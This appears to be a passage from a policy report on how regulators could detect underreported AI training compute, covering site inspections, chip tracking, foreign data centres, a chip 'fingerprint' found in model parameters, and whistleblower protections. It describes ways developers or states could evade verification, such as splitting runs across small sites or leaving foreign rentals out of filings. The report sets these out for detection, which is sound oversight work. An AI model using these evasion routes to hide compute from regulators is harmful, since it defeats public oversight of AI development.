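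Grid companies know which customers have large connections, even when the buildings look unremarkable from above. Their records can reveal smaller sites than satellite images can, but also list many factories, cold stores and ordinary data centres. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for AI chips because power has many other uses, and they consider satellite images and public information less robust supplements. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They argue that covert sites may be hard to detect, whereas only a few companies supply the chips.

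### Inspecting the site

Inspection is expensive, but it needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to check that declared chips stay there. An inspector inside a building can find a cluster of almost any size, including one too small to show up in the electricity total. But inspectors need permission to enter, and they will miss any site they don't know about.

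One inspection isn't enough, because companies can move chips afterwards. Tom's Hardware mentions cases in which companies removed chips from servers after an inspection. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia required its own staff to check the installation of one $120 million order because it was so large, but Epoch AI still lists the order as an alleged smuggling case. Cameras and unannounced return visits address this problem better than a longer first inspection would.

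An inspector auditing compute should check more than the rooms on the developer's plan. The inspector should ask the developer to explain any locked halls, network cables to other buildings, or cooling beyond what the declared chips need. This doesn't require seeing any code, data or model parameters.

### Baker and colleagues' six layers

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification for international agreements on AI. They divide the task into checking declared uses of AI chips and ruling out undeclared uses. Ruling out undeclared uses includes showing that nobody has a hidden AI data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips that could be used to break the rules.

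| Layer | How it works | The authors' main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, untrusted suppliers, and older chips that may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
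| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices test whether declared work accounts for all the computation | Unsolved technical problems, and a probable need for separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Participants may lie without being detected |
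| National intelligence | Agencies collect human, cyber and signals intelligence | The method is adversarial, and third parties can't easily verify the findings |

The last three layers seem the most useful against a cluster that is already hidden, because employees and intelligence agencies can reveal a site that has no monitoring equipment. Power sensors and network taps only work at sites where someone has installed them. The three technical layers would therefore work best if the verifier tracked every chip from the factory, but it is too late to do that for chips that are already missing.

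Baker and colleagues say that, in the long run, each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented. But they expect that developers or states could circumvent the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. They consider the personnel layers the closest to ready; whistleblower programmes, for example, need no complex technology. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Eight months later, Baker and colleagues still listed the design and manufacture of suitable network taps as an open problem.

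Their scheme may also be too coarse for the European threshold. It covers thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and they suggest a limit of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical. With the higher limit, the scheme could also miss violations of the American threshold, since 100,000 H100s are enough to pass it.

They assume that a developer will usually cheat in whichever part of the verification system is least likely to detect it, but note that small violations in several parts can add up. For instance, a developer could take 4 million chip-hours from its declared fleet and another 4 million from an undeclared cluster, which together are enough for 10^25 FLOP, though neither is enough alone. A verifier should therefore add the unexplained chip-hours from reconciliation to its estimate of hidden capacity before deciding that either is too small to matter.

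### Many small sites

Researchers have found that developers can train a large model across many small sites, at some extra cost. Scher and Thiergart warn that if an international agreement banned large training runs, even sites with about 5,000 chips might need monitoring. Such a site would draw about 7 MW, so analysts searching satellite images could easily miss it.

Tracking chips is the most direct countermeasure, because spreading a training run across more buildings does not reduce the number of chips it needs. A register that records each chip from the factory through every resale would let the verifier add up an owner's chips across all its sites. Until such a register exists, purchase records can provide some of the same information, especially if sellers have to name the final user and its parent company.

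American export rules have started to move in this direction. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, but the exporter must report those sales, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A separate part of the rule, on remote access, sets a threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s and applies it to the combined capacity of data centres that are networked to work as a unit. A compute-reporting law could do the same, so that developers couldn't get below the reporting threshold by dividing a cluster among buildings.

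Inspecting every small site would cost too much, but inspecting a random sample can still uncover an undeclared run. Suppose purchase records identify 200 sites with at least 100 AI chips, and ten of them belong to an undeclared run. Inspecting 45 sites at random would give about a 90% chance of visiting at least one of the ten. If the developer had divided the same chips among 20 of the 200 sites, about 22 visits would give the same chance. The inspector would still have to recognise what the chips were doing, so each visit should include a check of recent jobs and network connections.

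More sites also mean more landlords, electricians, suppliers and technicians who might notice something and report it. Investigators who find one site can then trace the others through shared purchase orders, payments and accounts. Similarly, Epoch AI says that investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often uncover its earlier shipments.

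## Checking training done in foreign data centres

Officials can inspect a data centre only with permission from the country it is in. If the developer in the earlier examples had rented its 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, the 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP would still count under European law, but European officials could not enter the building to check the number of chips unless Malaysia agreed.

Training abroad is often lawful, and developers do it to find chips, space or cheap electricity. A training run takes the same number of operations wherever it happens, so a developer underreports only if it leaves the foreign training out of the total it reports. A regulator has fewer ways to detect that omission when the data centre is abroad.

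### Power over the market and power over the chips

The EU has leverage over foreign developers because they want European customers. The AI Act covers every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. Before putting a model on that market, a developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaching its obligations, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office can demand information and access and, as a last resort, order the model off the EU market.

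Regulators can use these powers to get documents and answers from the developer, but not from the company that owns the data centre, because that company has put no model on the European market. The representative mostly knows what the developer has told it. The Act requires the developer to document compute and training time, but not where the chips were.

Open models are another gap. A foreign developer that publishes its model under an open licence needs no representative in Europe unless the model poses systemic risk. If it understates its compute to stay below 10^25 FLOP, it also avoids having anyone there who must produce the records. Ordering an open model off the market would also do little once people have downloaded it.

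American export law gives the government power over chips even after they leave the United States. A company needs a licence to supply Nvidia's most advanced chips to a Chinese firm, including outside China. But in August 2026 the law still dealt mainly with goods that change hands or cross borders. According to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Caijing magazine article republished by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, a Chinese company generally didn't break the law by sending a training job over the internet to a data centre in Southeast Asia. The article gives three exceptions. A company on an American blacklist couldn't rent restricted chips without permission, nobody could use a shell company or false papers to deceive the provider, and nobody could smuggle the chips into China afterwards.

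People in the data-centre business told Caijing that many Chinese companies had settled on training abroad and running inference at home. A verifier who reconciled chip-hours only at such a company's Chinese sites could find, from accurate records, that inference accounted for every hour, and so miss the training done abroad.

### The accusation against Moonshot

The main current case concerns Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking export controls. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he wrote on X that the company had acquired servers containing GB300s, part of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell generation, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Some accounts, including Caijing's, left out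 the word "likely".

*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If that is true, even a complete European count for K3 would leave out the compute used to train Fable.

Moonshot and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, replied the next day that Chinese AI was the product of self-reliance and openness, and that China opposed turning trade and technology into political issues. His reply, as Caijing quoted it, didn't mention Thailand or the chips.

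The law treats the two parts of the accusation differently. If Moonshot acquired GB300 servers without a licence, somebody probably broke the export rules, wherever the servers were. But if it only rented time on another company's GB300s in Thailand, it may have done nothing illegal unless one of Caijing's exceptions applied. The legality of such rentals is also open to dispute, because the American rule of November 2026 makes assertions about the legality of earlier remote access that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

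On 7 August, foreign media reported that the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had begun reviewing how Chinese AI companies obtained Nvidia chips and computing power through third parties abroad. Caijing says it was the first such review to focus on remote rental of computing power as well as smuggling.

Later reporting supports the idea that Moonshot depends on chips in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing. The sources are anonymous and don't say which chips or which country. Still, Moonshot would have no reason to expect such a delay if it rented little computing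 abroad.

### Traces of the chip in a released model

Developers often don't say which chips they used to train their models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, showed in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that a model's parameters can sometimes reveal which chips it was trained on.

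The method relies on the random numbers that a developer fills a model with before training. A program generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. On an AI chip, many threads generate them in parallel, and the number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. The same seed therefore arranges the numbers differently on chips with different core counts. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H800, have 132 cores in their usual data-centre form, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

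Training changes a model's parameters but can leave them with a faint resemblance to their starting values. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the starting values that best matched each model's published parameters. Owen (2026) points out in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the whole finding depends on a single inferred thread count.

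Six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips:

| Company | Last model listed as Hopper | Models that match Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

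With so many combinations, some will match by accident. The researchers measure a match in sigma, the number of standard deviations above the average random result. The largest of N random results is roughly √(2 ln N) sigma, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion results, close to the researchers' figure of about 8. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, so chance isn't a plausible explanation.

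A high sigma doesn't rule out a systematic mistake, such as another kind of chip that arranges the numbers in the same way. The researchers looked for alternatives and found one, specially configured AMD hardware, which also needs a licence for export to China. They ruled out the AMD hardware for V4-Flash and think it very unlikely for the other five models. They also reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips for V4-Flash and K3.

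In a test on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, the method was right every time. That is reassuring, although 24 successes are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. It is also reassuring that the method doesn't find Blackwell in every model. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper, and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which the company says it trained on other chips, showed no trace of Nvidia chips.

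The trace shows which type of chip generated a model's initial parameters. Generating them takes very little time, and a developer could do it on one machine and train on others. Unemployment Labs says the result supports, but does not prove, the conclusion that Blackwell chips did the training. In practice, most developers probably initialize a model on the cluster that will train it. A single model can also combine parameters initialized on different types of chip. Kimi K2.7-Code, for example, has Hopper-era parameters and a small part that matches the B200 or B300.

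For the Moonshot case, the evidence now looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| K3 started on a GB200 or GB300 | The trace in its parameters | Well supported |
| Moonshot trained K3 on such chips | The trace and Kratsios's "likely" | Probable |
| The chips were in Thailand | Kratsios's post | Alleged |
| Moonshot acquired GB300 servers of its own | Kratsios's post | Alleged |
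| Moonshot broke export law | Depends on who owned the chips and how it got access | Unproven |
| Moonshot underreported its training compute | None; Kratsios didn't accuse it of this | No basis |

The trace doesn't show whether a chip was a GB300 or a GB200, or whether a Hopper chip was made for the Chinese market or barred from it by the United States. It also doesn't show where the chip was.

### From the type of chip to the amount of compute

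The trace doesn't contain a count of operations either. Unemployment Labs estimated the size of the clusters in a separate calculation. It used the token formula to estimate training compute, then divided that by what one Blackwell chip could do in two to three months, assuming 35% utilisation. This gave 2,000 to 3,000 chips for K3, with a wider range of 1,000 to 8,000. The same method gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek had disclosed using 2,048.

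If a GB300 peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, the best estimate for K3 is roughly 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The wider range is about 7 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so K3 could be above or below the European threshold. The researchers can therefore be almost certain which chip the model started training on and still be unsure of the compute by a factor of five. The estimate also depends on the number of training tokens.

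The trace is more useful for testing a figure that the developer has already given. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model on 2,500 H100s for 75 days at 35% utilisation, but the parameters match a GB300. The number of chips and the time may both be true, and the total would still be wrong:

- With H100s: 2,500 × 6.48 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 = 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP
- With GB300s: 2,500 × 6.48 × 10^6 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

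Naming the wrong chip would move the model's reported compute from well above the European threshold to well below it. The mismatch wouldn't prove that the developer had named the wrong chip, since it might have started the model on a borrowed GB300, but it would justify asking for the logs.

A shared seed can also suggest that one model was built from another. K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3, and Unemployment Labs thinks it may be K3 with further post-training. If so, its training compute total under the European rules must include K3's. The shared seed doesn't prove this, because a developer can use the same seed for two separate runs.

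The method requires the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model, though the AI Office could request access to them. It will probably become less reliable now that developers know about it, because those with something to hide can be more careful about what they publish.

### The American restrictions of November 2026

Congress began to address remote chip rental before the Moonshot case. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat remote access to restricted chips as an export, according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). The bill was still in the Senate in August.

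The government then acted without it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, still regulates the chips but makes the licence depend on who will use them. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to a firm with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later wants to serve a Chinese one on that scale. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies.

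The rule's cutoff is about 760 H100s, which at 35% utilisation can perform 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. This happens to be just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But the rule doesn't combine chips at unconnected sites, so a developer that rented 700 H100s at each of several sites might pass the European threshold without being covered by the rule.

Chinese companies expected something like this. A week before the rule took effect, The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reported that some had contacted foreign data centres about reserving capacity. Suppliers and lenders also reacted quickly. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* cited an industry insider who said Nvidia had told partners it would suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand for the time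 being.

On 23 November, the Commerce Department also filed papers to add Megaspeed and its affiliates in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Megaspeed is the Singaporean company that imported more chips than Nvidia could find at its sites. *The Trump Administration’s Megaspeed Blacklisting Comes With a Glaring Loophole* (Wright, 2026) quotes a policy expert who considers the listing nearly useless because it lacks a key provision.

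The November rule gives Chinese developers a new reason to leave chips they rent abroad out of their European filings. Before the rule, a developer that rented chips in Malaysia could usually say so. Now a truthful filing might be evidence that somebody lacked a licence. The restrictions may reduce the amount of foreign training but make reports about the rest less honest.

### What works across borders

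Provider records are the best evidence of how much compute a customer rented. The November rule requires data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, which should make it easier to connect an account with the developer behind it. But providers keep these records to satisfy American export officials and have no general duty to show them to the AI Office. The practical solution is for the AI Office to ask the developer to have each provider send the contract, usage records and chip type directly to the Office, so that the developer can't edit them. A refusal wouldn't prove underreporting, since a provider may have other customers to protect, but it would be a good reason to check the rest of the developer's filing more closely.

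Checking where chips are is becoming easier. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data-centre chips must prove where the hardware is, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. This should help to find chips that a provider has moved or resold, but it does much less to detect remote training, because the chips are where they should be. If Moonshot did rent GB300s in a Thai data centre, they could all have passed a location check while Moonshot used them to train K3.

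Company filings can show that money went abroad, but they are poor evidence of where the computing happened. Caijing reports that Singapore accounts for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue by billing address, but that more than 99% of the equipment billed there went elsewhere. The developer's own filings are more useful. The research spending that MiniMax disclosed for its Hong Kong listing should include spending on chips it rented abroad as well as at home. Lenders may know more than the published accounts show. Yicai Global reports that lenders to a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients delayed a loan extension, citing due diligence.

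Job adverts can indicate which chips a developer uses. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) examined which chips companies wanted engineers to work with. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. A developer's claim to have pre-trained a very large model on domestic chips alone is therefore unusual enough to check. However, Epoch AI warns that the adverts don't show how much compute a company has.

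The finished model is the only one of these sources that a regulator can examine without help from the provider or the host country. Examining it can show the number of parameters, the likely type of chip used and sometimes a connection to an older model. It can't show how many hours the chips ran, so the model is most useful for checking the provider's records.

Inspectors can enter a foreign data centre only under an agreement with the host country. Host governments have reason to hesitate, because letting foreign officials question data-centre customers may drive some customers away, and the projects can be large. Thailand this year approved a $24.8 billion ByteDance project to add servers for TikTok. The United States relies on pressure instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider import restrictions and new chip licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion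 of its rule. This pressure may persuade a host to look for banned chips, but it gives the host no reason to help the EU check a lawful training run.

A narrow agreement would be easier to accept. The host's own inspectors could visit the site, confirm the type and number of chips and the dates the developer used them, and send only those facts to the AI Office. The developer's code and the other customers' names would stay in the country. The agreement would also have to settle whether the AI Office can pass the facts to American export officials. If it can, Chinese developers will be much less willing to tell the office where they trained.

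## Getting evidence from employees

Inspectors can't enter a foreign data centre without permission, but someone who works there or used its chips from another country can tell a regulator what happened. Employees can also explain things that logs and meters don't record, such as why a company labelled a run as research.

### Who would know

Different employees know different things about a company's compute. Cluster operators see which jobs ran on which chips, and for how long. Training engineers know the model's size and the number of training tokens, so they can quickly work out the compute used. Finance staff see cloud invoices and chip purchases. Compliance staff know what the company told the regulator, but they usually rely on the engineers for the underlying numbers.

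The people who know the true figure often don't know the reported one, because European notifications are confidential and a developer that claims to be below the threshold may not file one at all. In the example run, a manager could change 15 trillion tokens to 10 trillion in the final document without any engineer noticing. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. A public list of notified models would also help, because engineers could see if a model they worked on was missing.

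Training a large model involves many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out data-centre and supplier staff. But most contributors have no reason to know the total compute. The number of people who must know about a deception depends on the method, and the last column of this table gives only a rough guess of that number.

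| What makes the figure too low | Who could expose it | Fewest people who must know |
|---|---|---|
| A false total in the filing | Whoever compiled it, or an engineer who sees it | Two or three |
| Synthetic data left out | The team that generated the data, if it sees the filing | A few |
| A run split among affiliates | Engineers, and the finance and legal staff who arranged the contracts | Ten or more |
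| Training booked as research | Engineers on the run, their managers and cluster operators | Dozens, though many may see nothing wrong |
| An undeclared cluster | All of these, plus builders, electricians, security guards and chip suppliers | Dozens to hundreds, many outside the company |

A false total is the easiest of these to keep secret, but it would not match the company's own logs. Tips are most useful for finding an undeclared cluster, because so many people have to know about it.

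### How often employees expose fraud

The best evidence comes from corporate fraud, because nobody has comparable data on AI developers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with assets of at least $750 million, using about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

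The true share of frauds exposed by employees may be higher, because a journalist credited with exposing a fraud may have had a secret source inside the company. But all the cases were settled or still pending, so some may not have been frauds.

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), has a larger and more recent sample. It covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so they exposed about 24% of the frauds.

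ACFE's sample consists of frauds against the employer, so it is a worse match for compute reports than Dyck and colleagues' cases, in which companies allegedly misled investors. An employee who reports a colleague's theft helps the company, but reporting a false filing may lead to a fine and delay a product. In ACFE's sample, frauds by owners and executives typically ran for 23 months before detection, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. A developer could release a model and replace it before a fraud that lasted 23 months was detected.

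Neither study shows how likely an employee is to report a fraud, because both include only frauds that somebody discovered. Employees of AI companies could be more or less likely to report fraud than the employees in these studies. Many of them worry about the technology and could easily find another job. But they often own shares in the company, and an engineer may consider an unreported 10% of compute a technicality. A regulator should take tips seriously without treating their absence as a sign that a company is honest.

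### What the law protects

A law that protects employees only when they warn of danger is of little use for exposing underreported compute, since a false compute figure may not endanger anyone. The law also needs to protect employees who report a breach of the rules.

| | European Union | California | Proposed US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Protection since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Bill |
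| Covers a false compute figure? | Yes, if it breaches the AI Act | Only if it reveals a breach of SB 53 or another law | Only if it breaches federal law |
| Covers danger without a breach? | The reporting tool accepts such reports | Only for safety staff, and only for catastrophic risks | Yes |
| Protects contractors? | Yes, if EU law governs their contract | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports of any violation of the Act, including a missing notification or false documentation. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous, attach documents and answer officials' questions through a secure inbox. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and normally reports on its follow-up within three months, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, an article in the European law journal eucrim.

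Before 2 August 2026, people who used the EU's whistleblower tool for the AI Act had to rely on confidentiality. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the EU as saying that legal protection against retaliation covers reports about the Act only from that date. AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers, says this protection is for people whose contracts are governed by EU law. That would exclude most engineers at the leading American developers.

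California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to state their compute, so a low figure isn't a breach in itself. But a developer breaks the law if it has used more than 10^26 operations and releases a model without the required report. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated it and reports this to the authorities. An engineer who calculated 1.2 × 10^26 operations from the model's real size and token count should meet that standard.

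Such a report could show that the law applies to a company. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two developers publicly known to be above the threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

SB 53 also lets safety staff report catastrophic risks even if no law has been broken. The risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold that has little to do with whether a compute figure is accurate. The law does not protect contractors, although developers often use them for safety testing.

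Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their boards on it every quarter. Reporting internally is risky if executives ordered the false figure. But it creates a dated record that a verifier can later request to find out whether management knew.

An engineer in San Francisco who reveals that their employer reported a false compute figure in the EU may not be protected by either EU or California law. The EU's protection depends on the engineer's contract, and California's general whistleblower law covers breaches of local, state and federal rules. This gap is serious because the EU is where developers have to report a compute figure, and many of the people who know the true figure work in California.

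**Federal law.** The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an AI-related violation of federal law, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. No federal rule now requires developers to report training compute, so the bill wouldn't protect someone who exposed a false figure unless the figure broke another law. It would protect someone who exposed illegally acquired chips, because export controls are federal law. If Congress brought back compute reporting, the bill as written would also protect people who exposed false figures.

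Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial tracker, showed no progress beyond referral to a committee as of June 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text that month as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in August.

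Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announces a bill that would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. The bill might protect an employee who reports that their company misled customers about compute.

### Contracts and retaliation

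AI companies have used contracts to discourage people from speaking out. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

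SB 53 bans contracts that prevent safety staff from reporting violations of the act to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, according to its text on FindLaw. The federal bill would go further by making any waiver of its protections unenforceable, including a clause that requires disputes to go to private arbitration first.

Companies have legitimate secrets, but an employee can give a useful tip without revealing them. The employee can name a cluster, the dates and a job number, and the verifier can then request the records. Baker and colleagues propose letting the verifier and the company agree on what employees may disclose, excluding copies of models, data and code.

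Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Among the named employees in Dyck and colleagues' study, 82% said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different work. That is probably only about 20 people, but their colleagues would have noticed what happened to them.

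California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit is a bigger deterrent, since the employee can claim damages and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. The federal bill would add reinstatement and double back pay.

Protection alone may not produce many more reports. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections Congress passed in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, had any effect.

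### Rewards and false reports

Paying employees to report fraud seems to work better. In healthcare, where the US government pays many of the bills, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in their sample and 14% of those in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for other differences between industries. The employees who won such cases received $46.7 million on average, though a few huge awards could account for much of that.

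The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their tips help it collect. Baker and colleagues report that it awarded $600 million in 2023, which implies at least $2 billion in fines, though some of those may date from earlier years. An employee who reports a false compute figure could qualify for an award only if the company had also broken securities law, for instance by giving the same figure to investors.

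Neither SB 53 nor the EU's tool offers rewards, and a reward set as a percentage of the fine wouldn't always be enough. To replace Kokotajlo's $2 million, a regulator that paid out 10% to 30% of a fine would have to collect roughly $7 million to $20 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the reward for one violation would be at most $300,000. A fixed minimum reward would make more sense in California.

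Rewards could also encourage false accusations. In the 2007 version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government did not increase frivolous lawsuits. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm the allegation independently. That should be practical for compute, because investigators can compare an allegation about 10,000 chips in a particular month with logs, invoices and power data.

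Employees who wrongly accuse a developer may more often be mistaken than malicious. In the example run, an engineer who used hardware utilisation would calculate 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and might think that the reported 9.0 × 10^24 was a lie, although recomputed activations could explain the difference. The AI Office should therefore ask for the inputs behind an employee's figure, which it can do through the anonymous inbox, before it accuses anyone.

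### Interviewing employees

Whistleblowers have to come forward on their own, but a verifier can choose which employees to interview, and an employee may unintentionally reveal that a reported figure is false. For the example run, the verifier could separately ask a cluster operator how many chips the job used, a data engineer how many tokens the model was trained on, and an accountant how much the company paid. None of them needs to know the total compute or suspect underreporting. If the filing gives 10 trillion tokens and the data engineer remembers 15 trillion, the verifier knows to request the record of the token count.

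A company can coach its staff to give a false account, but they would have to agree on many details, such as when the run crashed and which team was waiting for the chips. Honest employees can also remember events differently, so a contradiction is a reason to check the records but seldom proof of a lie.

Baker and colleagues describe a stricter procedure for international agreements. The company regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier has secured. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so the company can't tell who said more. Employees use a supervised computer to read the declarations about their own work, and neither side watches the screen. The verifier hashes the files to confirm that they match the declarations it received.

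The company could send the wrong people, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking employees' publications and testing whether they know what someone in their job should know. Anyone who took part in the deception could also report it during the visit.

### When a state is hiding the training

A government that hides a training run can not only fire witnesses but also watch employees, block their messages and threaten their families. Baker and colleagues propose offering people who report violations money and asylum or refugee status. Asylum would be of little use unless it covered close relatives, and the witness would still have to get out of the country or reach the verifier's building.

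Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. They point out that these methods have strong precedent and can test many kinds of claims, including those about chip production. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, mainly because a state could select a small group of loyal people, watch them closely and tell each only what they need to know. Defectors have exposed secret weapons programmes despite such precautions, but nobody knows how many programmes had no defectors.

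The caution seems justified for a false number in a declaration, which a few trusted officials could agree on. It is less convincing for a hidden cluster. A state can choose its engineers for loyalty, but it also needs chips, electrical equipment and maintenance, and some of the suppliers may be abroad. To defeat monitoring devices as well, it needs people with rare skills. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier could identify most of the leading ones and give each a chance to talk privately.

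Automation could make secrecy easier. Baker and colleagues warn that as AI takes over engineering work, fewer people will need to know about a training run. They suggest training AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but concede that the people in charge could remove this behaviour. Whoever ordered its removal could still become a witness. Data centres will also need people to build and maintain them for some time, so employees may remain a better source of evidence about hidden chips than about what those chips computed.

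## How concealment was uncovered in other regulated fields

Nobody seems to have publicly proved that an AI developer underreported its training compute, so there is no record of how long such a deception lasts or how it is discovered. Five cases from other fields give some idea. In each, a company or government reported something false or incomplete and was eventually found out.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

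American law limits how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful pollutant, a car may emit per mile. Manufacturers show that a car complies by running it through a fixed driving cycle in a laboratory. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that turned the pollution controls on during this test and off on the road, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Engineers had started designing the engine in about 2006 and soon realised that it couldn't meet the new American limits and also satisfy customers.

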